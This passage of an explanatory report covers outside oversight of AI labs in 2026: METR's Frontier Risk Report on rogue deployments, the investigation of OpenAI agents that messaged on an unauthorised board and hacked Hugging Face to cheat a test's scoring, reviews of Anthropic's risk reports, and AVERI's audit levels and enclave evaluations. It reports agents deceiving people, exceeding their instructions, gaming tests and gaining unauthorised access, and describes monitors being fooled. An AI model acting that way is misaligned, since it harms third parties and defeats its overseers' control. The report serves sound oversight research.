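California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The unfair competition law lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes, so the state could still invoke SB 53, but the suit is not an official endorsement of The Midas Project's claims.

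California's lawsuit also compares OpenAI's conduct with its promises. Attorney General Rob Bonta says OpenAI misleadingly assured the public that it tested its models under strict control. He also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, which a watchdog limited to public documents could not have established. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson says the suit appears to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

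Bonta used his powers to obtain one notable disclosure from OpenAI, which told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But he says the company answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is accurate, even a state that can compel evidence has struggled to see much more than Johnston can.

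### Does the method punish clear promises?

The Midas Project can check whether a company assigned the twelve ratings it promised. If the company had promised only to "consider relevant risks", there would have been nothing to count. The method is therefore more likely to find fault with companies that make precise commitments, even though outsiders should want more such commitments.

Companies can also rewrite a promise before they have to keep it, as four did with their pledges to pause. Checking only whether each company followed its current framework would have missed those changes.

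A watchdog can respond by tracking changes to companies' frameworks. Old versions are easy to save, and METR keeps a public list of the frameworks with their dates. SB 53 also requires large developers that make a material change to their framework to publish the new version within 30 days and give their reasons. Tracking doesn't stop a company from lowering its standards, but it makes that harder to hide.

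Reinterpretation is harder to catch than a change in wording. The text of OpenAI's framework stayed the same when the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, so software that compares versions would have found nothing. Someone had to compare the system card with the framework to notice that the two didn't obviously match.

The law's effect on vague promises is less certain. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework covering certain topics, including its thresholds and safeguards, but the developer can still write vaguely about each one. The law's ban on misleading statements also exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, and an ambiguous promise makes that defence easier.

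## METR: assessments made with access inside the companies

METR can see some of what The Midas Project can only ask about, including companies' internal models and unpublished documents. It started as a project of the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit, and became independent at the end of 2023. In 2026 METR assessed four companies at once, investigated the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, and reviewed Anthropic's account of its own risks. It took no payment for this work, but the terms of access differed each time.

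### The Frontier Risk Report

On 19 May 2026 METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, on the dangers of the AI agents that companies use internally. In February and March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and gave it non-public information, such as how they used those models. METR assessed whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission.

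METR studied the means using six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. Agents could finish software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They did much worse at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an adversary.

To assess motive, METR collected incidents in which agents had deceived people or overstepped their instructions, including some that companies had reported privately. Agents routinely did both on hard tasks, either to finish the task or to appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken an egregious step to gain long-term power.

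The opportunity depended on how well the companies watched their agents. Technical details from the companies led METR to conclude that their best models couldn't reason at length without writing the reasoning out, where a monitor can read it. A METR researcher also spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But those monitors weren't reading the researcher's notes. METR thinks they would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had read the notes, and that a model's written reasoning would expose it in the same way.

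METR summarized the result for its donors in its *Progress Report* (2026). Agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. They couldn't have hidden a large one from a company actively investigating, or kept it running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

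The reassuring half of that conclusion holds only if the company is looking, and it covers only the models of early 2026. METR also relied partly on the companies' own statements, including that they hadn't deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look legible. If one of them had, its monitors might be reading text that the model had learned to write for them.

METR gave each company a private report and let it approve which of its non-public evidence would be disclosed, according to the announcement in *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. The companies had no editorial control over the conclusions. This arrangement probably helped persuade four competitors to take part, but it limits how the public can use the result. For example, METR told its donors that the companies' monitoring systems were "of variable quality" but didn't say whose were worst. By contrast, the Future of Life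 Institute's index ranks the companies, but without access to their internal information.

METR wants to repeat this kind of assessment on a schedule, instead of testing each model when it is released. The attack on Hugging Face two months later supports this approach, because most of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI had never meant to release. Testing only at public release would have missed that model.

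### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI didn't know about the attack at the time, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The company then asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to study how the agents had behaved. Two METR staff and one Redwood researcher worked at OpenAI's offices for six days.

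In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Their written reasoning suggests that they mostly wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets can't be exploited in the intended way, and the agents that started looking for cheats had usually received one of these targets.

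OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI requested the last question and set the period, from 26 June to 13 July.

The agreement did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how the behavior had arisen in training. It also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes.

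On 5 July, before the attack, OpenAI began a security investigation after its agents overloaded an internal system. It paused a number of tests, made changes and approved a restart on 7 July. By the next day agents were using an unauthorised message board again. Wijk and colleagues could report this sequence, but it wasn't their job to work out why OpenAI's changes had failed. Some limits were unavoidable in an investigation meant to take two days, but this one left a clear gap. California's lawsuit is largely about how well OpenAI controlled its tests, and Wijk and colleagues' investigation provides little evidence about that.

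OpenAI shared more data. It first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the sample favoured agents that attacked and was a poor guide to how the agents behaved in general. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The two sets overlap and together contain about 1,300 transcripts.

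The investigators checked whether the transcripts OpenAI gave them covered nearly all the relevant activity on the board. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in the transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity. Other assessors could use the same check whenever a company chooses what to hand over. It can't show whether a company edited the transcripts, so on that point the investigators relied on OpenAI's assurance and on having found no sign of editing themselves.

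The investigators also corrected mistakes on their return visits. They had thought a word that kept appearing in the messages was the name of a project phase. On the third visit, they learned that it was the name of an agent.

### Using a suspect model to read the evidence

Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. At an ordinary reading speed, a person would need about 100 hours to read two million tokens, so three people could have read only a tiny part of the evidence. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using roughly $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. Copies of the same model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack.

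Wijk and colleagues acknowledge problems with this. The model made errors that they didn't notice for some time. It tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and it once described a malicious and deceptive act without making clear that it was either. They didn't catch the model lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

This affects some findings more than others. The counts of agents and messages are fairly reliable because the investigators could check them against the raw data. The investigators also say, in Greenblatt's (2026) shorter post under the same title, that agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". That finding came from an automated search of the transcripts, and a model that interprets agents' behavior charitably would tend to undercount deception.

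OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The private version of the report had more than 100 verbatim passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some context on how the main model was trained and used. The investigators say that, apart from the cuts marked in the text, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

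Wijk and colleagues write in a footnote that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this "impacted judgment calls" while they drafted and negotiated the text. They stand by their substantive conclusions and deserve credit for disclosing this. But the footnote is more worrying than the redactions, because it means OpenAI had some influence over the wording before it asked for any changes. A reader should therefore give more weight to the report's counts and dates than to its tone.

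### Low risk, but for a different reason

In October METR reviewed Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August. The report argues in eight claims that Anthropic's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims that their developers didn't intend. It first says that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning that they probably couldn't do much harm unnoticed. It then argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that Anthropic's safeguards would probably limit the harm from most kinds of misalignment.

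*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the reviewers call their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers say none of their conclusions changed while Anthropic was checking the text.

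Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

It may seem odd to accept a conclusion and reject most of the argument for it. But a catastrophe of this kind requires several things to go wrong together, so the risk is roughly a product:

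chance the model is capable of it × chance it is misaligned × chance the safeguards fail

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company and a reviewer agree on a 2% chance that the model is capable enough. The company puts the other two chances at 2% and 50%, and the reviewer puts them at 25% and 80%.

| | Capable | Misaligned | Safeguards fail | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company, today | 2% | 2% | 50% | 0.02% |
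| Reviewer, today | 2% | 25% | 80% | 0.4% |
| Company, stronger model | 50% | 2% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Reviewer, stronger model | 50% | 25% | 80% | 10% |

The company and the reviewer could both call today's risk low. But if the next model is much more capable and nothing else changes, the company's estimate would still be 0.5%, while the reviewer's would be 10%. The actual risk could be higher than the table shows, because a more capable model might also be better at hiding its misalignment and evading safeguards.

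So the agreement between METR and Anthropic may not last, and it is only a small part of what makes the review useful. A company can rely on good safeguards for its next model too, at least for a while, but it can't rely on limited ability in the same way, because it is working to make its models more capable. Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that the relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow.

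### The examples Anthropic withheld

Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic may have had good security reasons for leaving out the examples, but the public version makes the monitoring look better than the full version does. Outsiders should therefore trust Anthropic's public claims about monitoring somewhat less, though they can't tell how much less because they don't know whether the examples were minor or serious lapses.

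METR's warning is valuable because METR could say whether the missing information supported or weakened the company's conclusions, while Reed and her co-authors could show only that a company's report lacked certain kinds of information. METR could do so only because Anthropic chose not to use its veto.

### The second round and its redactions

METR says a second risk assessment exercise took place between August and October 2026. The result appears to be two documents about Anthropic that METR published on 5 November. They cover how much AI is speeding up the development of better AI. That speedup matters a great deal if the main reason for calm is that models aren't yet very capable, because it affects how long that will stay true.

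METR had already reviewed Anthropic's case on this subject in May, and concluded that the company's February risk report didn't adequately support its own conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied on a survey about how people used its models. METR objected to the survey's sample size, questions and framing, and added that people are known to be poor at answering such surveys accurately. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before it could fully automate it.

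By autumn, Anthropic had given METR a private version of its risk report and extensive other non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The threshold is meant to prompt action before a danger arrives, but the public didn't hear about the possible crossing until nearly four months after 15 July.

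The second document, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is much more heavily redacted than METR's earlier work. METR could publish its top-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

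Anthropic has a decent reason for redacting the evidence, since if it has found a way to make AI research much faster, publishing the details could speed up a race that worries METR as much as anyone. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to read it. Readers most need to see evidence when it is ambiguous, and here they have to rely on METR's judgment.

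### Comparing the terms

| | Frontier Risk Report (May) | Hugging Face investigation (August) | Review of misalignment risk (October) | AI research speed-up at Anthropic (November) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Internal models and non-public information from four companies | About 1,300 transcripts, the agents' messages, talks with nine OpenAI researchers | Anthropic's internal risk report | Private risk report and extensive other internal data |
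| Company's control | Approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose | Could redact non-public information, except general scope and terms | Could veto or redact anything | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had |
| What stayed private | A separate report to each company | Some context on the main model's training and use, and many verbatim quotations | Nothing in the review itself | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

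The October review had the harshest terms on paper, since Anthropic could have suppressed it, but it was published uncut. The November assessment had much better access, but most of its best evidence was redacted. A statement that a company made no redactions is therefore weak evidence of openness, because the company may have shown the assessor little that it would need to cut.

No single ranking of the four would be fair. The August report is the easiest for an outsider to check, although OpenAI narrowly limited the questions. The November report probably comes from the best-informed reviewers, but readers can check less of it. AVERI's proposed levels of assurance are one attempt to label such differences.

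### Companies choose what METR may examine

The most common objection to all this work is that METR needs a company's permission to do it. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted METR to have the access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates plane crashes, and suggested that legislators should require this if companies won't agree to it.

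METR doesn't really dispute the premise. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it says it never intended to claim that it had audited anything. It argues that limited access is better than none, that it tells readers what the limits were, and that each investigation makes it easier to ask for more access next time. Some evidence supports the last point. OpenAI extended a two-day visit to six days, and Anthropic at first let METR read a report, then later opened up its internal data.

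Preparing for an outside review can itself uncover incidents that a company has missed. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic might well have missed the fourth incident if it hadn't been gathering transcripts for METR.

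Companies also have some legitimate reasons to limit access. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. But an evaluator that holds secrets from several competing AI companies is an attractive target, so Anthropic or OpenAI could fairly ask how well METR protects what it learns.

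Ajeya Cotra, one of the three Hugging Face investigators, wants readers to depend less on evaluators' judgment. In a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims, because most are too vague to prove or disprove. She proposes that outsiders produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own view and tell which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to companies. The public would still have to trust evaluators not to lie outright, but wouldn't have to trust them to get every difficult judgment right.

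Cotra says the Hugging Face report got "pretty far" by this standard, and that a careful reader can interpret it about as well as she can. That seems right for most of the report, though outsiders can't read the 1,300 transcripts. Six weeks after her essay, the November assessment fell well short of the same standard.

### Friends and spouses at the companies

Some critics doubt that METR's staff are independent enough to use good access well. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

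The best evidence for the first charge is METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had dated or lived with the people being audited would normally count as having a conflict of interest, and thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself by that standard. The marriage between one of the Hugging Face investigators and Paul Christiano raises the same concern.

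METR's replies only partly address the concern about conflicts of interest. METR points out that Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's foundation only after the investigation, but this doesn't show whether he was already considering the post during it. METR also says that it reduces conflicts where it can and discloses the rest in its reports. It refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies.

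Its published findings are a better defence. A reviewer that wanted to please Anthropic would hardly have called the company's risk report "far from adequate" or reported that its monitors were easy to fool. A sceptic could answer that both autumn reviews still agreed that the risk was low, which is the conclusion Anthropic most wanted. I don't think the public record can settle this while readers can't see the evidence behind the conclusions. Personal ties matter less in a report like the one on Hugging Face, because a biased count of agents or messages would be comparatively easy to challenge.

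Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. When Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in September, he compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its results. But bank supervisors have legal authority, whereas Anthropic could end METR's access at any time. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR meets the financial test, but it can't do this kind of work without the company's cooperation.

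METR said in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. The money may help with staffing, but hiring won't necessarily weaken the social ties in such a small field.

### Reviewing how a model was trained

METR's questions at OpenAI didn't cover how the agents came to behave as they did. OpenAI staff told the investigators that the models had been setting up unauthorised message boards during training since at least May. One researcher also mentioned that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some cases, which might explain why they took orders from one another so readily. The investigators couldn't follow up either lead under the agreement.

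The day before it reached that agreement, METR had described what a fuller investigation would need. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, outsiders would have to run the models involved, reproduce the behavior in similar situations, read complete transcripts and interview staff. They would also search the training data for earlier incidents of the same kind. In the most thorough version, they would remove parts of the training data and see whether the behavior changed.

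At OpenAI, the investigators got most of the transcripts and spoke to nine researchers in some depth. They had no access to the training data and couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and closed to its own researchers too.

Apollo Research has proposed that outsiders review training runs. If a company penalises a model whenever it visibly cheats, the model may learn to stop cheating or may learn to cheat less visibly. Tests of the finished model can't easily distinguish these outcomes, because the model could look equally well behaved in both cases. A reviewer who could see what the company had rewarded and penalised, and how the model's behaviour changed during training, would have a better chance of telling them apart.

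Companies are likely to resist. Anthropic gives training information as an example of what it considers too commercially sensitive to publish, and OpenAI redacted the main model's training, among other subjects, from the Hugging Face report.

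## AVERI: levels of assurance and a test hidden from both sides

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) studies how auditors could examine commercially sensitive material, such as training records, without exposing it, and how they should tell readers how much to trust the results. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched the nonprofit in January 2026. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes it as a think tank that isn't really trying to be an auditor, although it runs pilot projects to show that new kinds of audit can work.

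AVERI's founding paper has 48 authors, including Steven Adler, who later co-founded Guidelight, and staff of METR, Apollo Research and SaferAI. Not all of them endorsed every claim in it, so its levels of assurance are a proposal rather than an agreed standard.

### Why audit a whole company

An auditor can be right about a model and still be wrong about the company that made it. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error" and describe four ways it can happen.

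- The auditor examines the wrong model. A company runs many at once, including research models, versions for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. The unreleased research model in the Hugging Face attack is an example.
- The company changes the settings. The same model can become more dangerous when its developer gives it a new tool or loosens a filter, so a finding can go out of date within days.
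- Safe parts combine badly. A model may refuse a harmful request in one chat but help someone who splits the request across several. The reverse also happens, since strong controls can keep a model with alarming abilities fairly safe.
- The auditor tests the front door only. A company may protect its public service well and its model weights badly. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the filters the auditor tested.

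Brundage and colleagues therefore want audits to cover computing hardware as well as models and management. Large training runs need a lot of chips, so a company that can't account for how it used its chips may have a model it hasn't disclosed.

The argument is convincing, but acting on it makes the auditor's job much harder. Nobody yet has a standard way to combine findings about models, chips and management into one judgment of a company, and Brundage and colleagues list this problem as a subject for research.

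### Four levels of assurance

An AI Assurance Level (AAL) indicates how confident an auditor is, not how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

AAL-1, or limited assurance, covers one AI system and takes a few weeks to a few months. The auditor can question several versions of the model, read its chain of thought and switch its filters on and off. The company also supplies some internal documents and written statements, which the auditor takes largely at face value. An audit at this level can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, or documents that plainly contradict the company's policy. It justifies only a narrow conclusion, for example that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks.

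At AAL-2, moderate assurance, the auditor spends months examining one or more systems and the company's wider practices. The evidence includes samples of training and testing logs, records of computing use, past incidents and interviews with staff in several departments. The auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that the model under audit is the one customers get. These checks can reveal that a company was careless or reported only its best results. The auditor could then say that the company followed its release procedure for a particular model, but would still be assuming that the samples were typical and that nobody was lying.

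AAL-3, high assurance, requires a multi-year engagement. Auditors have full access to every model and to training data, and the authority to examine anything that worries them. They follow major decisions as staff make them, and someone other than the company pays for the audit. At this level, auditors could say that the company had no undisclosed training run above an agreed size. That conclusion would still depend on nobody having tampered with the monitoring equipment and on at least one auditor being honest and competent.

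AAL-4, very high assurance, is for readers who think the company will cheat if it can. Several independent teams make surprise inspections, offer rewards to whistleblowers and take sample chips apart to check for tampering. Brundage and colleagues borrowed this level from arms control, and suggest that the United States and China might one day need it to check that the other is keeping to a safety agreement. At this level, an auditor could say that a company had kept to agreed limits even if it had tried hard to evade them. The remaining risk is a method of cheating that even well-funded experts haven't thought of, or an unknown flaw in long-studied cryptography.

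Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more, and audits at the top two levels cost several million dollars a year. They call these estimates loose.

In January 2026 they judged that the best existing work reached AAL-1, and named one of METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic among the first examples. They concede that some other professions wouldn't call AAL-1 work an audit. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as the next goal for the companies with the most advanced models.

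### One claim at four levels

Suppose a company says, "We test every model before staff use it." Outsiders would need an auditor to check this.

| Level | What the auditor could check | What the auditor could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | One model's test report and internal release date, both supplied by the company | The documents for this model fit the claim |
| AAL-2 | Logs, computing records and interviews for a sample of models | The company tested the sampled models first |
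| AAL-3 | Every major training run and internal release, as it happens | The company tested every major model first, unless someone tampered with the monitoring |
| AAL-4 | Tamper-evident records from the hardware, plus surprise inspections | The company almost certainly tested every model first, even if it had wanted to hide one |

The word "every" causes most of the difficulty. Imagine that staff started using 20 models last year and the company skipped the tests for two of them. An AAL-2 auditor who picks five models at random will miss both with this probability:

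15/20 × 14/19 ≈ 55%

Checking ten models instead of five would cut the chance to about 24%. Both figures hold only if the company's list of 20 is complete, which an auditor at this level can't guarantee.

The assurance levels don't define what counts as a test. A company that promised to test each new model could keep that promise by asking it ten easy questions, and an AAL-4 auditor could confirm with great confidence that the company had done so.

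### Why the top two levels aren't feasible yet

At the higher levels, auditors must know that they have seen everything that matters. One way to check is to compare the total capacity of a company's chips with the work its records account for. If the records account for 97% of the chip time, a secret training run can have used at most 3%, which limits how large a hidden model could be. But this comparison would not reveal that someone had turned off a safety feature or carried a model out of a data centre on a USB stick, because neither uses a noticeable amount of computing power.

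Auditors also need to know promptly when something changes, since a finding from last month may no longer hold. That requires automatic monitoring inside the company and a way to be sure the monitoring is reliable.

Secrecy is another problem, because the evidence that would reassure the public is often what a competitor or a spy would most want to see. A cryptographic technique called zero-knowledge proofs offers a partial answer. It lets a company prove a statement about its data without revealing the data, but it still needs too much computing power for practical use at scale.

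Brundage and colleagues guessed in January that AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon. They also suggested placing auditors among a company's staff, which OpenAI and Anthropic both began doing to a limited extent that autumn. AVERI's pilot in August 2026 dealt with secrecy in a common kind of assessment, in which an evaluator asks a model questions.

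### Why both sides have something to hide

If a developer sees an evaluator's questions, the questions may end up in its next model's training data, even by accident, and the model could then score well from memory. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the participants' joint report on the pilot, cites work by Ruijie Xu and co-authors as strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training of roughly half of 31 models.

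The pilot took its questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium backed by companies including Google and Microsoft. AILuminate has 24,000 human-written prompts covering 12 kinds of hazard. MLCommons has published 1,200 prompts as a demonstration, but it administers the benchmark privately. It keeps reserve sets to replace prompts that have leaked or no longer distinguish between models. MLCommons also plans to turn the results into a risk label for buyers, which would give developers more reason to want the prompts in advance.

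MLCommons (2026) reports that AILuminate scored 75 out of 100 for longevity on BenchRisk, a framework for judging benchmarks, against a median of 5 for the 26 benchmarks assessed. MLCommons calls BenchRisk independent, but Sean McGregor of AVERI led the work on it, and AVERI is a member of the group that develops AILuminate. The score therefore isn't fully independent, though it may well be fair, since private questions should last longer than published ones.

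The company keeps the model's weights secret because they are extremely expensive to produce and anyone who obtained a copy could run the model without the developer's safeguards. Trask and colleagues know of no case in which a company gave an outside evaluator its frontier weights so that the evaluator could keep a benchmark private.

The evaluator usually sends its questions to the company's servers, and the company promises not to keep them. In Google DeepMind's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) say that such promises have long kept test questions confidential. That may be true, but an evaluator has no good way to check.

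### How the sealed test works

The alternative is a secure enclave, a protected environment inside a computer chip. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so even the owner of the computer can't read it. The chip also produces a signed fingerprint of the software running in the enclave. Anyone who knows the expected fingerprint can check that nobody has substituted a different program.

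Engineers designed enclaves to protect a customer from the company whose computers it rents. Trask and colleagues use an old puzzle to explain how an enclave can also protect two users from each other. Two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short program that takes both balances, outputs who has more, and then deletes everything. Each millionaire checks the program's fingerprint and then submits their balance.

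This works because both millionaires can read the whole program. An AI company doesn't want an evaluator to read all the code that runs its model, and an evaluator may want to hide how it analyses the answers. But most of this code is standard mathematical operations that are already public, and the company's secret is how it combines them. So each side may black out parts of its code, as long as software confirms that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list. None of these operations can send data out of the enclave, so the evaluator can approve code it can't fully read.

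The full procedure has six steps.

1. The company prepares its weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator prepares its questions and its own code.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. The only special power this brings is the ability to switch it off.
3. Each side asks for the signed fingerprint and checks it.
4. Each side uploads its material in encrypted form. They can first exchange dummy versions to make sure that their code works together.
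5. Each side reviews the other's code. Nothing runs until both approve.
6. The enclave puts the questions to the model and releases the result to one or both sides, as they agreed beforehand.

Google DeepMind calls this a "double-blind" evaluation. The phrase comes from medical trials, where neither patients nor doctors know who is getting the real drug. Here it means only that neither side sees the other's secret.

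### The Gemini pilot

AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, on a single Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, supplied the program that handled the uploads and approvals. The questions came from AILuminate's reserve, so no model had ever processed them. They covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI encrypted the questions and decrypted the answers, and its own staff graded them. The Singapore AI Safety Institute separately tested the same model with its own private questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

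OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes an earlier trial in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute. That trial used GPT-2, an old public model, and a few rows of a public dataset, so neither side risked exposing a secret. In 2026 both sides used real secrets. The 2026 test is probably better evidence for the method than the earlier trial, because Google's security staff and lawyers had to be satisfied that the weights were safe.

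AVERI gave Google a confidential report with written findings and some small-scale figures, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. AVERI took no payment. No score for the model was made public, so the public learned how the test worked but not how Gemini had done. Canadian guidance from ISED says that evaluators should share enough to support decisions about deploying a system, but the pilot gave prospective customers no results to base such a decision on.

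Customers might not have learned much from a score anyway. Google released Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in July 2025 as the fastest and cheapest model in its family. By August 2026 it almost certainly wasn't frontier AI as Brundage and colleagues define it (no more than a year behind the best), though Google DeepMind calls it "frontier class".

Running a model inside an enclave adds less than 5% to the computing work. Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review now take the most effort, and that both should get easier as contracts and software become standard. Model size is a harder problem, because the largest models need many chips working together and the pilot used one.

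### What AVERI had to take on trust

AVERI couldn't inspect all of Google's code. Gemini relies on some of Google's own versions of the standard operations, and the engineers decided that replacing them with public ones would be too much work for this project. Some of the code was therefore neither inspected nor covered by the approved list. Google told AVERI, which accepted this.

Outsiders also can't fully rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its fingerprint, because each build uses private signing keys. And Google's own services signed and verified the report from which AVERI learned what the enclave was running.

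These gaps matter more because the cloud provider in the pilot was Google, the company from which AVERI was hiding its questions. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker don't work together against them. Isaac and colleagues write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", but it would be safer to say that Google had no ordinary way to see them. The set-up protects well against accidental leaks, which are probably the more common problem, but it wouldn't satisfy the sceptic for whom Brundage and colleagues designed AAL-4. Renting the enclave from a different cloud company would remove part of the difficulty.

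Trask and colleagues also don't describe any check that the weights Google loaded matched those behind its public product. Under AVERI's own framework, an AAL-2 assessment should include one. Hiding the questions doesn't prevent a company from substituting a safer model, though there is no sign that Google did so.

Nearly everything known about the pilot comes from the organisations that took part. Half of the joint report's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, and OpenMined names Google among its early funders. The participants deserve credit, though, for publishing the weaknesses themselves.

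### What a secret test leaves out

The most serious objection is that hiding the questions solves a problem in testing but leaves the company's conduct unexamined. This is true of the pilot. A perfectly secret test of a public Gemini model couldn't show whether Google tests its internal models before staff use them, or who can overrule the safety team. AVERI's founding paper warns against drawing conclusions about a whole company from one system.

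But secrecy is also one of the main reasons companies give for withholding evidence about their conduct from auditors. Anthropic's cuts to METR's November assessment are one example. In principle, an auditor could run an agreed program over a company's internal records inside an enclave and receive only the answer to one question, such as how many models staff had used before the models were first tested for safety. The pilot didn't try this. As with any enclave, the program could search only the records the company chose to load. If the company left a model out of its records, the answer would be wrong, but the fingerprint would still match.

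Apollo Research has proposed a way for outsiders to review training runs. As MINT Research describes it, they would first test unfinished versions of a model, then look at the training data, and finally review how the developer responded to warning signs. Enclaves could suit the first step. Apollo tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run. In one scenario, an early version sided with its grader against the developer's wishes 40% of the time, and a late version did so 87% of the time. Testing only the late version would have missed the change. But to find out whether staff noticed such a change and what they did about it, an auditor would have to read their decisions and ask them.

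## Who pays AI evaluators: the FrontierMath dispute and the rules that followed

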